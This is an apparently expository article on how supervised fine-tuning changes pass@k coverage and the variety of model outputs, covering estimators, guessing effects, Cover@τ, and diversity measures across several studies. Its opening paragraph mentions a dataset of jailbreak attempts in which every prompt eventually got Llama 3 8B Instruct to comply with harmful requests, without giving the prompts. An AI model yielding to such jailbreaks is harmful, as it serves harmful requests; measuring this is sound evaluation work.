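The power law fails when there are too few very hard cases. One of their datasets measured attempts to jailbreak models into complying with harmful requests. Every prompt worked on Llama 3 8B Instruct at least once within the available attempts, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. SFT could cause the opposite problem by pushing some success probabilities almost to zero. That part of the distribution controls coverage at large k, but a small sample barely shows it.

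Researchers usually extrapolate by fitting a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because the points are correlated and unequally noisy, and because the power law may appear only at values of k beyond the measured range. In their tests, some fitted lines predicted pass rates above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it directly to the number of correct answers for each problem, then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also give new samples to the problems with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems add little information about pass@k at large k. They tested this combination on maths, coding and jailbreaking data, using 10,000 attempts per problem to check the estimates, and it came closest to the true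 values. On the real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of the sampling strategy from that of the fit.

Even a good fit leaves some uncertainty. For example, one model might solve every problem with probability p = 0.5 per sample, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, both get about half the answers right, and adding more problems won't distinguish them. Yet pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and 50% for the second. Two samples per problem would reveal the difference, because only the first model would sometimes answer the same problem once correctly and once incorrectly.

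Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. With n samples per problem, the distribution of correct-answer counts fixes only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Pass@k for larger k also depends on higher powers, which the counts usually leave open. They used the 10,000-attempt data from Brown and colleagues to calculate which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with smaller samples:

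| Test and model | Compatible with 16 samples per problem | Compatible with 64 | Based on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% | 93.3% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 92.5–100% | 96.8–96.9% | 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

The ranges for 64 samples understate the uncertainty because they assume that the tester knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would require unlimited problems. These tests have only 127 to 140 problems. For the smaller model on MATH with 16 samples per problem, a deliberately cautious 95% interval that allows for the limited number of problems typically ran from 58% to 100%.

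Singh and Singh also checked the beta-distribution method using equal numbers of samples per problem instead of the adaptive strategy. With 64 samples, it predicted a pass@1000 of 91.3% for the smaller model on MATH, compared with 93.4% when calculated from all the attempts with slight statistical smoothing. An error of two points could easily reverse the order of two checkpoints. On GSM8K, the predicted failure rate was about 200 times too low. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and all the others more than 20% of the time, and the smooth curve, fitted mainly to the easy problems, did not account for the hard one. Coverage was off by only 0.2 points, so this error matters mainly when counting rare failures.

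A prediction is most useful when the tester checks it against more real samples on at least some problems, for both the reference and the fine-tuned model. Accurate predictions for one model don't guarantee accurate predictions for the other, because fine-tuning may have changed the shape of the distribution. Reports should keep direct estimates and predictions separate.

### Lucky guesses and weak tests

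Even a perfect estimate of pass@k can include wrong solutions counted as correct. A maths scorer usually checks only the final answer, which the model may reach by guessing. With 30 equally likely answers, 100 random guesses include the right one 97% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is harder, but 256 uniform guesses per problem would still solve 23% of the problems on average.

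Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show the effect on a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. They attribute this to the small number of possible answers and argue that pass@k at large k mixes reasoning ability with chance. Their experiment does not show how many of the successes were guesses, because the scoring did not take the reasoning into account.

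Lucky guesses can make SFT look more harmful than it is. A model whose wrong answers vary will eventually hit the right one by accident, while a model narrowed by SFT may repeat the same mistake. A tester can estimate this effect by scoring each problem's samples against the correct answer to a different problem of the same type, so that any pass@k above zero comes from coincidence. The estimate is rough because a model's guesses usually depend on the question.

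Programming tests have a similar weakness when the test suite misses cases. If a model never writes a correct program but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. These false passes are often systematic. A program that mishandles empty inputs will pass every time if no test includes one. Drawing more samples will not expose the mistake, but adding tests can. Aphale and Liu used HumanEval+, which has many more tests per problem than HumanEval.

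Checking every answer by hand is impractical, but the tester can check problems with only one or two passing answers. At large k, such a problem can count almost as much toward the score as one that the model solves reliably. Reading those answers, or running the programs on extra tests, catches many of the errors that affect the score most. The tester should apply the same check to every model.

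### Counting only problems solved reliably

Dragoi and colleagues propose a different remedy, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that the model solves with a probability of at least τ. In practice, the tester counts the problems for which c/n is at least τ. In the earlier example, the model with p = 0.5 on every problem covers 100% of the problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8. The model that always solves half of the problems covers 50% at both thresholds.

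Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

For a single problem, Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = p and 0 above it, so the integral gives 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over problems gives the general result. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 64, 96% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@64 is a very weak measure of whether the model solves problems reliably.

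The new measure can distinguish between models with similar pass@1. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the resulting models on five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems. The models trained with GRPO and a variant called GSPO had almost the same pass@1, at 17.9% and 18.0%. On the new measure, the GRPO model scored higher at τ = 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%) but lower at τ = 0.8 (12.0% against 15.4%). The experiment did not compare SFT checkpoints, but the same calculation works for them.

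Thresholds also introduce sampling errors. A problem with p = 0.15 should not count at τ = 0.2, but with 20 samples it has a 35% chance of producing the four correct answers needed. An earlier measure, G-Pass@k, avoids this bias by estimating the probability that at least a share τ of k samples are correct. The counting argument behind the pass@k estimator also works for G-Pass@k if we count the sets of k answers that contain at least τk correct ones.

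Choosing a threshold also means judging which successes matter. With 30 equally likely answers, a guesser succeeds 3.3% of the time, so a threshold below that does not exclude guessing. A threshold of 5% would, but it would also exclude a hard problem that the model solves by sound reasoning once in fifty attempts, even though a reliable verifier could pick out that answer. Cover@τ cannot distinguish the two cases because it checks only the final answer. Another measure, CoT-Pass@k, also requires the written reasoning to be correct, which addresses the problem directly but needs a trustworthy way to check the reasoning.

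## Reading a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k

For k independent answers to one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct, which is pass@1. Pass@k therefore rises whenever pass@1 rises, which Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) state as a lemma in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls only in an average over several problems, and only if the model has become more likely to solve some of them and less likely to solve others.

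A fall in average pass@k is not direct evidence that the correct answers have become less varied. If a model solves the dollar problem in half of its samples, its pass@4 is 0.94 whether the correct solutions all split the money into five shares or use ten different methods. Fine-tuning could remove nine of those methods without changing pass@4, as long as the model still solved the problem in half of its samples using the tenth.

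At large k, the fall in pass@k comes almost entirely from problems the model rarely solves. On a hard problem, a drop in p from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers pass@1 by only four points but lowers pass@16 from 0.56 to 0.15. Pass@16 hardly changes if p drops from 0.9 to 0.5 on an easy problem.

### Pass@2 and the spread across problems

The case k = 2 has an exact formula. A problem's error is 1 − p, the chance that one answer is wrong, and two independent answers are both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Averaging this over the test set gives the mean of a square, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Therefore

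pass@2 = 1 − (mean error)² − variance of the error across problems

Two invented checkpoints show how the terms can pull against each other:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.3 on every problem | 0.9 on 40% of problems, 0.01 on the other 60% |
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.366 |
| Squared mean error | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Variance of the error | 0 | 0.19 |
| pass@2 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
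| pass@16 | 0.997 | 0.49 |
| pass@256 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Going from A to B lowers the squared mean error by 0.09 but raises the variance by 0.19, so pass@2 falls by 0.10 while pass@1 rises. The last row shows that B can still solve most of the hard problems, but it needs 230 samples for a 90% chance of solving a given one, compared with 7 for A. If B's success probability on the hard problems were exactly zero, its pass@16 would drop only from 0.49 to 0.40, but more sampling would never raise it.

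Variance can rise even when training improves the model. If a model that solves no problems learns to solve half of them every time, the variance rises from 0 to 0.25, its largest possible value, and pass@2 rises from 0 to 0.5. Pass@2 falls only when the variance grows by more than the square of the mean error rate shrinks.

For larger k, Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same two ingredients:

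pass@k ≤ 1 − ((mean error)² + variance)^(k/2)

The two sides are equal at k = 2, but the bound quickly becomes loose as k grows. For checkpoint B at k = 16, the upper bound is 0.98, twice the true value. The mean and variance of p also don't determine pass@k. A third checkpoint with p = 0.97 on 34.4% of the problems and 0.05 on the rest has almost the same pass@1 and pass@2 as B, but its pass@16 is 0.71 because its success probability on the hard problems is higher.

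To find where a fall in pass@k came from, a tester can compare the two checkpoints problem by problem. Chance alone will produce some apparent losses. If p is 0.05 under both checkpoints and the tester draws 20 samples from each, there is a 23% chance that the first checkpoint solves the problem and the second does not. The reverse is equally likely, so the useful comparison is between the numbers of problems lost and gained.

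### Small models trained for ten epochs

The most detailed study of this pattern is by Dang and colleagues, who trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for 10 epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH. Pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early in training for both models.

The distribution of errors on GSM8K changed as the step from A to B would suggest. With longer SFT, Gemma's mean error fell, but the variance rose because more problems ended up near the two extremes, where the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

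Dang and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on a single final answer for each problem, so that p moves towards 1 where that answer is right and towards 0 where it is wrong. Their counts of distinct answers and arithmetic sequences fell, which fits this explanation. But the counts combine right and wrong solutions, so they cannot show how many methods remained among the right ones.

The size of the fall in pass@k depends on how the tester samples. By default, Dang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off unlikely tokens, which can exaggerate narrowing. They also put the measured success rate into the pass@k formula, which tends to understate pass@k. In a separate comparison for Qwen-2.5-0.5B with a tuned temperature, overtraining lowered pass@k only slightly. Pass@8 was 76.0% at the best checkpoint and 73.7% at the last one, and the gap was 1.8 points at k = 2 and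 k = 4.

The last checkpoint could still produce many right answers, but they were less probable than wrong answers that it repeated. Dang and colleagues calculated how well the model would score if it submitted its k most probable distinct final answers instead of k independent samples. For the last Qwen checkpoint, this raised the score at k = 8 from 73.7% to 87.8%, because duplicates no longer used up attempts and a right answer only had to rank among the top eight. No ordinary sampling method can do this, since it requires knowing the probability of every final answer, summed over all the ways of reaching it. But the calculation shows that some of the loss comes from independent sampling.

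To remedy this, they propose averaging the weights of two checkpoints, a technique called WiSE-FT. Each weight in the new model is halfway between its value after the first epoch of SFT and its value at a later checkpoint. The averaged model had a high pass@1 and a high pass@k, and both kept rising as the later checkpoint received more training. Averaging lowered both the mean error and the variance, while sampling the last checkpoint at a temperature of 1.5 lowered the variance but raised the mean error. At least at this scale, a model can therefore give better single answers without losing coverage.

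Dang and colleagues also tested whether the difference had practical effects. On 500 MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5–7% better than the last SFT checkpoint when a selector chose among several answers, and its lead grew with the number of answers. It was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either the last SFT checkpoint or an early checkpoint chosen for its high pass@4. Averaging improved both pass@1 and pass@k, so neither result shows how much coverage helped by itself. The comparison with the early checkpoint suggests that high coverage alone is not enough to make a model a good starting point for GRPO.

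The pattern was weaker in the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose pass@k on AIME 2024 did not fall during 5 epochs of training on OpenThoughts. The variance across problems still rose, but on a test this hard it tends to rise because the model learns to solve some problems reliably. Averaging the last checkpoint with the one from epoch 3 again improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The pass@64 figures in this experiment are extrapolations, because each problem had only 40 samples.

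### Confidence in the wrong answer

The largest reported fall comes from Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on another 500. The training answers gave only the final result, with no working:

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
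| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Three more epochs added 3 points to pass@1 and took about 20 points from pass@256 and pass@4K. The results also held for Llama-3-70B.

Chen and colleagues trace the fall in pass@k to overconfidence. For each test problem, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer it produces by always picking the most probable next token. This probability rose from epoch to epoch, and by the end only a small share of the high-confidence answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly returns the same wrong answer.

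The level of confidence that maximises pass@k depends on k. Suppose a model's first-choice answer is right on 70% of problems and its second choice is right on the other 30%. If the model always gives its first choice, pass@k is 0.70 for every k. If it gives its first choice in 70% of samples and its second in 30%, pass@1 drops to 0.58, but pass@2 rises to 0.79 and pass@16 to 0.999. Pass@k is highest when the model gives its first choice with probability 1 for k = 1, 0.7 for k = 2 and 0.51 for k = 16. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on this best probability for longer lists of answers, and the bounds also fall as k grows.

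On this account, the loss of variety lowers pass@k on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because training has suppressed the alternatives that included the right one. Raising the probability of an answer that is already right does not lower pass@k.

Easy training problems seem to cause most of the fall in pass@k. At two points in the first epoch, Chen and colleagues calculated how one more training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early in the epoch, a step on problems at any level would raise it. Near the end, a step on the second-easiest level would no longer raise it, and a step on the easiest level would lower it.

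Their remedy replaces the ordinary SFT loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the training answer, with −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N), which rewards the model for producing the answer at least once in N samples. The new gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p grows. For N = 256, the factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 0.1, so training barely raises p further once it is well above 1/N. Models trained this way were less confident, and each did best at values of k close to the N used in training.

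The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary SFT because some of the coverage at k = 4,000 probably came from lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are short, and the model had to answer without writing any working, so part of the fall may be a loss of lucky guesses. The formal theorems in MiniF2F give a rough idea of the effect without them, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The modified loss helped much less there. Within 4,000 attempts, the standard model proved 37.4% of the theorems, and the model trained with the best version of the modified loss proved 39.5%.

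The lack of working also matters. Chen and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment with training answers that included the reasoning:

| Epoch | Loss | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 3 | Standard | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 5 | Standard | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | Modified, N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With the standard loss, pass@64 fell by 0.8 points between epochs 3 and 5. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.4 and 0.6 points, so the fall could easily be noise. The model's confidence in its most likely final answer also rose much less than in the first experiment. Compared with the standard loss, the modified loss still raised pass@64 by 3.4 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points, so some overconfidence remained with the standard loss even though pass@64 had barely fallen.

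### Fine-tuned models whose coverage rose

Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found no consistent collapse, were responding to *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier workshop paper by Dang, Baek and colleagues, whose abstract describes pass@k as deteriorating rapidly during SFT. The table gives the changes they measured between each of their four models and its starting model, in percentage points, with pass@1 first and pass@10 second:

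| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | +5.7, +13.5 | +11.9, +10.4 | +5.8, +9.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +9.0, +0.2 | +4.4, +2.2 | +6.1, −1.7 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +2.5, −3.6 | +0.8, +1.2 | +6.3, +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.0, +1.4 | −0.9, +0.4 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe all four models as trained with reinforcement learning, but S1.1-7B is an SFT model. The other three started from a small DeepSeek model that had already been through SFT, so their rows don't measure how SFT affects coverage.

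Pass@10 fell in two of Hochlehnert and colleagues' twelve comparisons, and pass@1 rose in both. This contradicts their claim that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too. Neither fall in pass@10 is strong evidence of narrowing, however, because each amounts to about one problem or less on these small tests.

The S1.1-7B row is much clearer. Pass@5 and pass@10 both rose by about 10 points or more on all three tests. This is good evidence that SFT on another model's reasoning can widen coverage relative to an instruction-tuned starting point. The evidence comes from a single model, but pass@k also did not fall in Dang and colleagues' 7B experiment, which used the same starting model and source of reasoning traces.

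In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) deliberately raised coverage with a method called DRY-SFT, which changes the training answers but not the loss. The model writes five solutions to each programming problem, one at a time. After the first, each prompt includes the earlier solutions and asks for a different approach. The researchers then remove the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tune the model on all five answers as if it had written each one independently. No step checks whether the answers are correct.

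They applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and drew 200 samples per problem. The table compares it with a control that trained on five solutions written independently, using the same loss and settings:

| Test | pass@1 before and after | pass@100 before and after | Change in pass@100 for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7%, 73.5% | 85.1%, 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5%, 64.8% | 74.9%, 87.4% | +1.8 points |
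| DS-1000 | 35.7%, 29.3% | 50.7%, 63.2% | −3.4 points |

DRY-SFT therefore produced the opposite pattern, with a lower pass@1 and a much higher pass@100. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it matched or overtook the original model by k = 2. Since its mean error was higher, the identity for pass@2 implies that the variance of the error across problems fell. The fine-tuned model solved 244 problems that the original never solved in 200 attempts, while the original solved 37 that the fine-tuned model missed. Sampling luck alone would have made these numbers roughly equal.

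In their main experiment, Fithian and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, but the gains also appeared on new ones. When they trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, pass@100 rose by 7 points on HumanEval+, 13 on MBPP+ and 17 on DS-1000.

Correct solutions also became more varied. The researchers compared the structure of programs that passed the tests and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 1. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on HumanEval+ and by slightly more on the other two sets. This increase should not be treated as the cause of the higher coverage, because the two results come from different kinds of problems. The score uses only problems with at least two passing programs among the first ten samples, which the model can already solve fairly often. The gain in pass@100 comes from problems that the model had almost never solved.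 Training on varied answers plausibly caused both changes.

Raising the original model's temperature achieved much of the gain in coverage without retraining, but its correct solutions were less varied than DRY-SFT's. On HumanEval+, the original model's pass@100 reached 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, against 96.0% for DRY-SFT, with overlapping confidence intervals. The structural difference between the original model's passing programs was only 0.18 at that temperature.

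The drop in pass@1 varied with the training data. Training on two or three solutions per problem instead of five still raised pass@100 by 8–11 points on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and any change in pass@1 was too small to detect. When Fithian and colleagues trained only on solutions that passed the tests, pass@1 was 1–2 points higher than with unfiltered solutions. Coverage stayed about the same on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and rose by a further 3 points on DS-1000.

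Across nine models, those whose passing programs were most alike before training tended to gain the most from DRY-SFT, and some with more varied programs lost coverage. Initial variety explained 65% of the differences in gain, although nine models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. DRY-SFT may work mainly by restoring variety that earlier training had removed. The study covers only programming.

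### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. In the reasoning experiment of Chen and colleagues, pass@64 after five epochs was 9.7 points higher than after one epoch and 0.8 points lower than after three. From the same run, a researcher could report that SFT widened coverage or that it had begun to reduce it. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a finished model with its starting point, while Dang and colleagues looked for a peak within a run, so both findings can be true of one model.

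The training answers also matter. The DRY-SFT control had as many examples as the main method, but it barely changed coverage on two of the three tests. The gain required answers that differed more from one another than the model's own independent samples did, and SFT on five answers per problem was not enough. The steepest fall came from repeating a single bare answer to each problem for four epochs. Repetition had a small effect even with varied answers. On MBPP+, a third epoch of DRY-SFT lowered pass@100 by 1.2 points compared with two epochs, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4.

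Differences in the range of k don't fully explain the studies' different results. Hochlehnert and colleagues stopped at k = 10, and a test that stops early can miss most of a loss among rarely solved problems. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a fall of 7 points at k = 16 grew to about 20 at k = 256. But Dang and colleagues saw a peak at k = 4, and S1.1-7B gained so much at k = 10 that a fall below its starting point at slightly larger k would be surprising.

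None of these studies varied repetition and the variety of training answers separately in one model. An experiment could do this by training the same model twice, once on a single solution per problem and once on several, and saving checkpoints throughout each run. It would need to measure pass@k up to at least k = 64 on hard problems that were absent from training. If coverage fell only in the run with one solution per problem, the cause would be the lack of variety in the training answers. If it fell equally in both, the likelier cause would be the length of training.

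## Measuring variety in wording, meaning and solution method

Pass@k does not measure how many methods or wordings a model's correct answers use, so testers have to compare the texts themselves to find out. Each available measure defines similarity between texts differently, so the same fine-tuned model can look less varied on one and more varied on another.

The tester must also decide which texts to compare:

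- Within one output. An answer that states "Brad gets 20 dollars" ten times has little variety of this kind.
- Across several outputs to one prompt. Best-of-N and RLVR depend on this variety.
- Across prompts, with one output for each. A model that gives the hero of every story the same name lacks this variety, even if its stories for any single prompt have different plots.

SFT can increase variety within an output while reducing variety between outputs. Most studies of lost diversity measure variety among the outputs to each prompt, then average the scores across prompts. Pooling the outputs to all prompts before scoring would mostly measure how much the prompts differ.

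### Words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a text contains T n-grams, of which U are different, then

distinct-n = U / T

Long texts reuse common words, so this ratio falls as outputs get longer. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, divides U by the number of different n-grams that T random draws from a vocabulary of V tokens would produce on average:

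EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The adjustment is often small. With 15,000 n-grams and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random draws would give about 13,900 distinct n-grams, so EAD is only 8% higher than distinct-n. Real text reuses words much more than random draws, and long outputs still tend to score lower.

Karouzos and colleagues averaged EAD over n from 1 to 5 and counted n-grams across all the responses to a prompt, so their score mixes repetition within a response with overlap between responses. Li and colleagues computed distinct n-grams within each response, which measures only repetition within a response.

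Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that compares a text with one or more reference texts. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others and averages the results. Since a higher score means more overlap, some papers report 100 minus Self-BLEU as a diversity score.

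In Self-BLEU, an output scores close to 100 if the set contains even one near-copy of it. Larger sets are more likely to contain near-copies, so Self-BLEU rises with the number of outputs, and scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. Klypa and Cherednichenko warn that the measure is unreliable for text such as code, where unrelated programs share many symbols and keywords.

Incoherent text can also make a model look varied on measures of wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested λ-PR, a training loss designed to preserve variety. The Self-BLEU of Mistral-12B's stories fell from 11.4 before any fine-tuning to 3.7 after training with λ-PR, but their quality, as rated by a language model, also fell, from 3.9 to 2.5 out of 5.

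### Distance in meaning

To compare meanings, a tester computes an embedding, or vector, for each output. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. For K outputs, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − (average cosine over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs)

If every pair of outputs were either identical (distance 0) or unrelated (distance 1), D would estimate one minus the collision probability. The expected value of D does not depend on K, so D is easier to compare across studies than Self-BLEU.

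The Vendi Score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different outputs. The tester puts them in a K × K table, divides every entry by K and computes the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It equals 1 when all outputs are identical and K when all are orthogonal.

Four outputs are enough to show how the measures differ. Suppose that outputs with the same meaning are word-for-word copies, that outputs with different meanings share no words and have orthogonal embeddings, and that no word appears twice within an output.

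| Four outputs | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU | Mean distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Three alike, one different | 0.50 | 75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.50 | 100 | 0.67 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If four outputs form two identical pairs, four of the six pairwise comparisons have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0, so the mean distance is 0.67. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, which give a Vendi Score of 2. If three outputs are alike and one is different, half the comparisons have distance 1, so the mean is 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 0.75 and 0.25, which give a Vendi Score of about 1.75. Both measures of meaning therefore rate the even split as more varied. Distinct-1 is the same for both sets, and Self-BLEU rates the even split as less varied because every output in it has an exact copy.

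The Vendi Score depends on sample size. If a model chooses evenly among four orthogonal meanings, its Vendi Score averages about 2.6 with 4 samples and 3.6 with 16, while its mean distance averages 0.75 at any sample size.

Embeddings of answers to one prompt are rarely close to orthogonal, because the answers share a topic, and this makes the Vendi Score hard to read as a count. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues report a score of 1.4 for the Olmo 3 version fine-tuned on answers from two teachers, whose outputs had a mean distance of 0.061 from each other. Sixteen outputs that were all 0.061 apart would score 1.45, although no two would be the same. A score near 1 therefore means that the embedding model places the answers close together, but they may still use several methods. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that the Vendi Score and the mean distance are computed from the same cosines,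 so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

Embedding distance can miss logical differences. "Jeff gets 80 dollars" and "Jeff gets 400 dollars" have similar embeddings but cannot both be right. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier addresses this by estimating the probability that one statement entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both orders of each pair, and define

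NLI diversity = 1 − (average over all pairs)

A score of 0 means the outputs entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on average, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

The NLI score has two weaknesses. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, comparing first with first, second with second, and so on. An extra opening sentence in one answer shifts every later match and can make two equivalent answers look unrelated. The score also cannot distinguish a range of opinions from inconsistency. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the finished reasoning model still scored slightly above 1, and Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether it was expressing different positions or contradicting itself.

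### Solution methods

For maths problems, Dang and colleagues used the fraction of distinct final answers and the fraction of distinct operation sequences. These measures take little compute and need no second model, but they ignore how often each answer or sequence occurs. If 97 of 100 samples give the same answer and the other three each give a different one, the fraction of distinct answers is 0.04, the same as for four answers with 25 samples each.

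Operation sequences are also a rough guide to method. In the dollar problem, splitting the money into five shares and solving x + 4x = 100 lead to the same arithmetic: add 1 and 4, divide 100 by 5, and multiply the result by 4. The measure would count these as one method, but it would count a solution that adds a final check, 80 + 20 = 100, as a new one.

For programs, the tester can compare abstract syntax trees (ASTs), which represent a program's structure as nested expressions and statements. Karouzos and colleagues extract every subtree up to height 4 from two programs and compute the Jaccard distance:

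AST distance = 1 − (subtrees in common / subtrees in either program)

If two programs have ten subtrees each and share six, their distance is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. Comments and spacing do not affect the distance. But it is high between a loop and a one-line expression that implement the same algorithm, and a single edit changes it more in a short program than in a long one. The score excludes programs that do not parse, so it may cover very different shares of two models' outputs.

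### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one pre-trained model:

- The Think line has three checkpoints. SFT on long reasoning traces from two teachers comes first, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then reinforcement learning.
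- The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT data come from more sources and contain no reasoning traces.
- The six RL-Zero checkpoints went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks cover summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, fiction and contested topics, and most have 500 prompts. Each model generated 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity.

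| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss in both lines that included it. In the Think line, the loss ranged from 45% on IFEval, a test of following format instructions, to 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. Reinforcement learning without SFT can leave most of the variety intact, as it did in the RL-Zero models, but these models also improved less. Their pass@1 on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 93% for the finished Think model and 80% for Instruct.

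Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, so its 38% loss is what remained after two rounds of SFT. Nobody measured how the broader data would have affected the pre-trained model directly. Karouzos and colleagues calculate that the second round recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. They describe the loss as larger after Think-SFT on all 15 tasks, but their scores for each task show that the broader data did not restore diversity on three of them. The loss rose from 45% after Think-SFT to 51% after Instruct-SFT on IFEval, and from 52% to 61% on WildBench, a collection of difficult user requests. On HumanEval, the two losses were equal.

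Lexical diversity often moved in the opposite direction from semantic diversity. On story writing, SFT alone raised EAD from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered mean embedding distance from 0.54 to 0.24, which is most of the change in the finished Think model. Across all tasks, Think's SFT raised EAD on ten and lowered it on five, including GSM8K, where it fell from 0.45 to 0.36.

The NLI score showed a third pattern after Think's SFT, falling on eight of the 12 tasks it covers and rising on four. On Alpaca prompts, it rose from 0.68 to 0.89 while embedding distance dropped from 0.32 to 0.14. A researcher who used only EAD or only the NLI score could report that SFT had made the model's responses to these prompts more varied.

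Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so all the scores cover only final answers. A Think model may reach the same answer by several methods and then summarise them in nearly the same words, whereas Instruct models write their working in the answer itself. This makes the comparison between the Think and Instruct lines uneven, and the 62% may overstate how much variety of method the Think line lost.

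To test whether the format caused the loss, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. On GSM8K, this left Think-SFT's mean distance almost unchanged, at 0.057 compared with 0.061. They conclude that removing the reasoning never restored diversity, but their own figures contradict this for summarisation:

| Think-SFT on | Pre-trained model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
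|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 |

Summary quality also dropped without reasoning. On CNN/DailyMail, a language model rated Think-SFT's summaries above the reference summaries in 97% of cases with reasoning and 56% without, so some of the recovered variety may come from worse summaries. But for most other tasks, the results support the view that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights.

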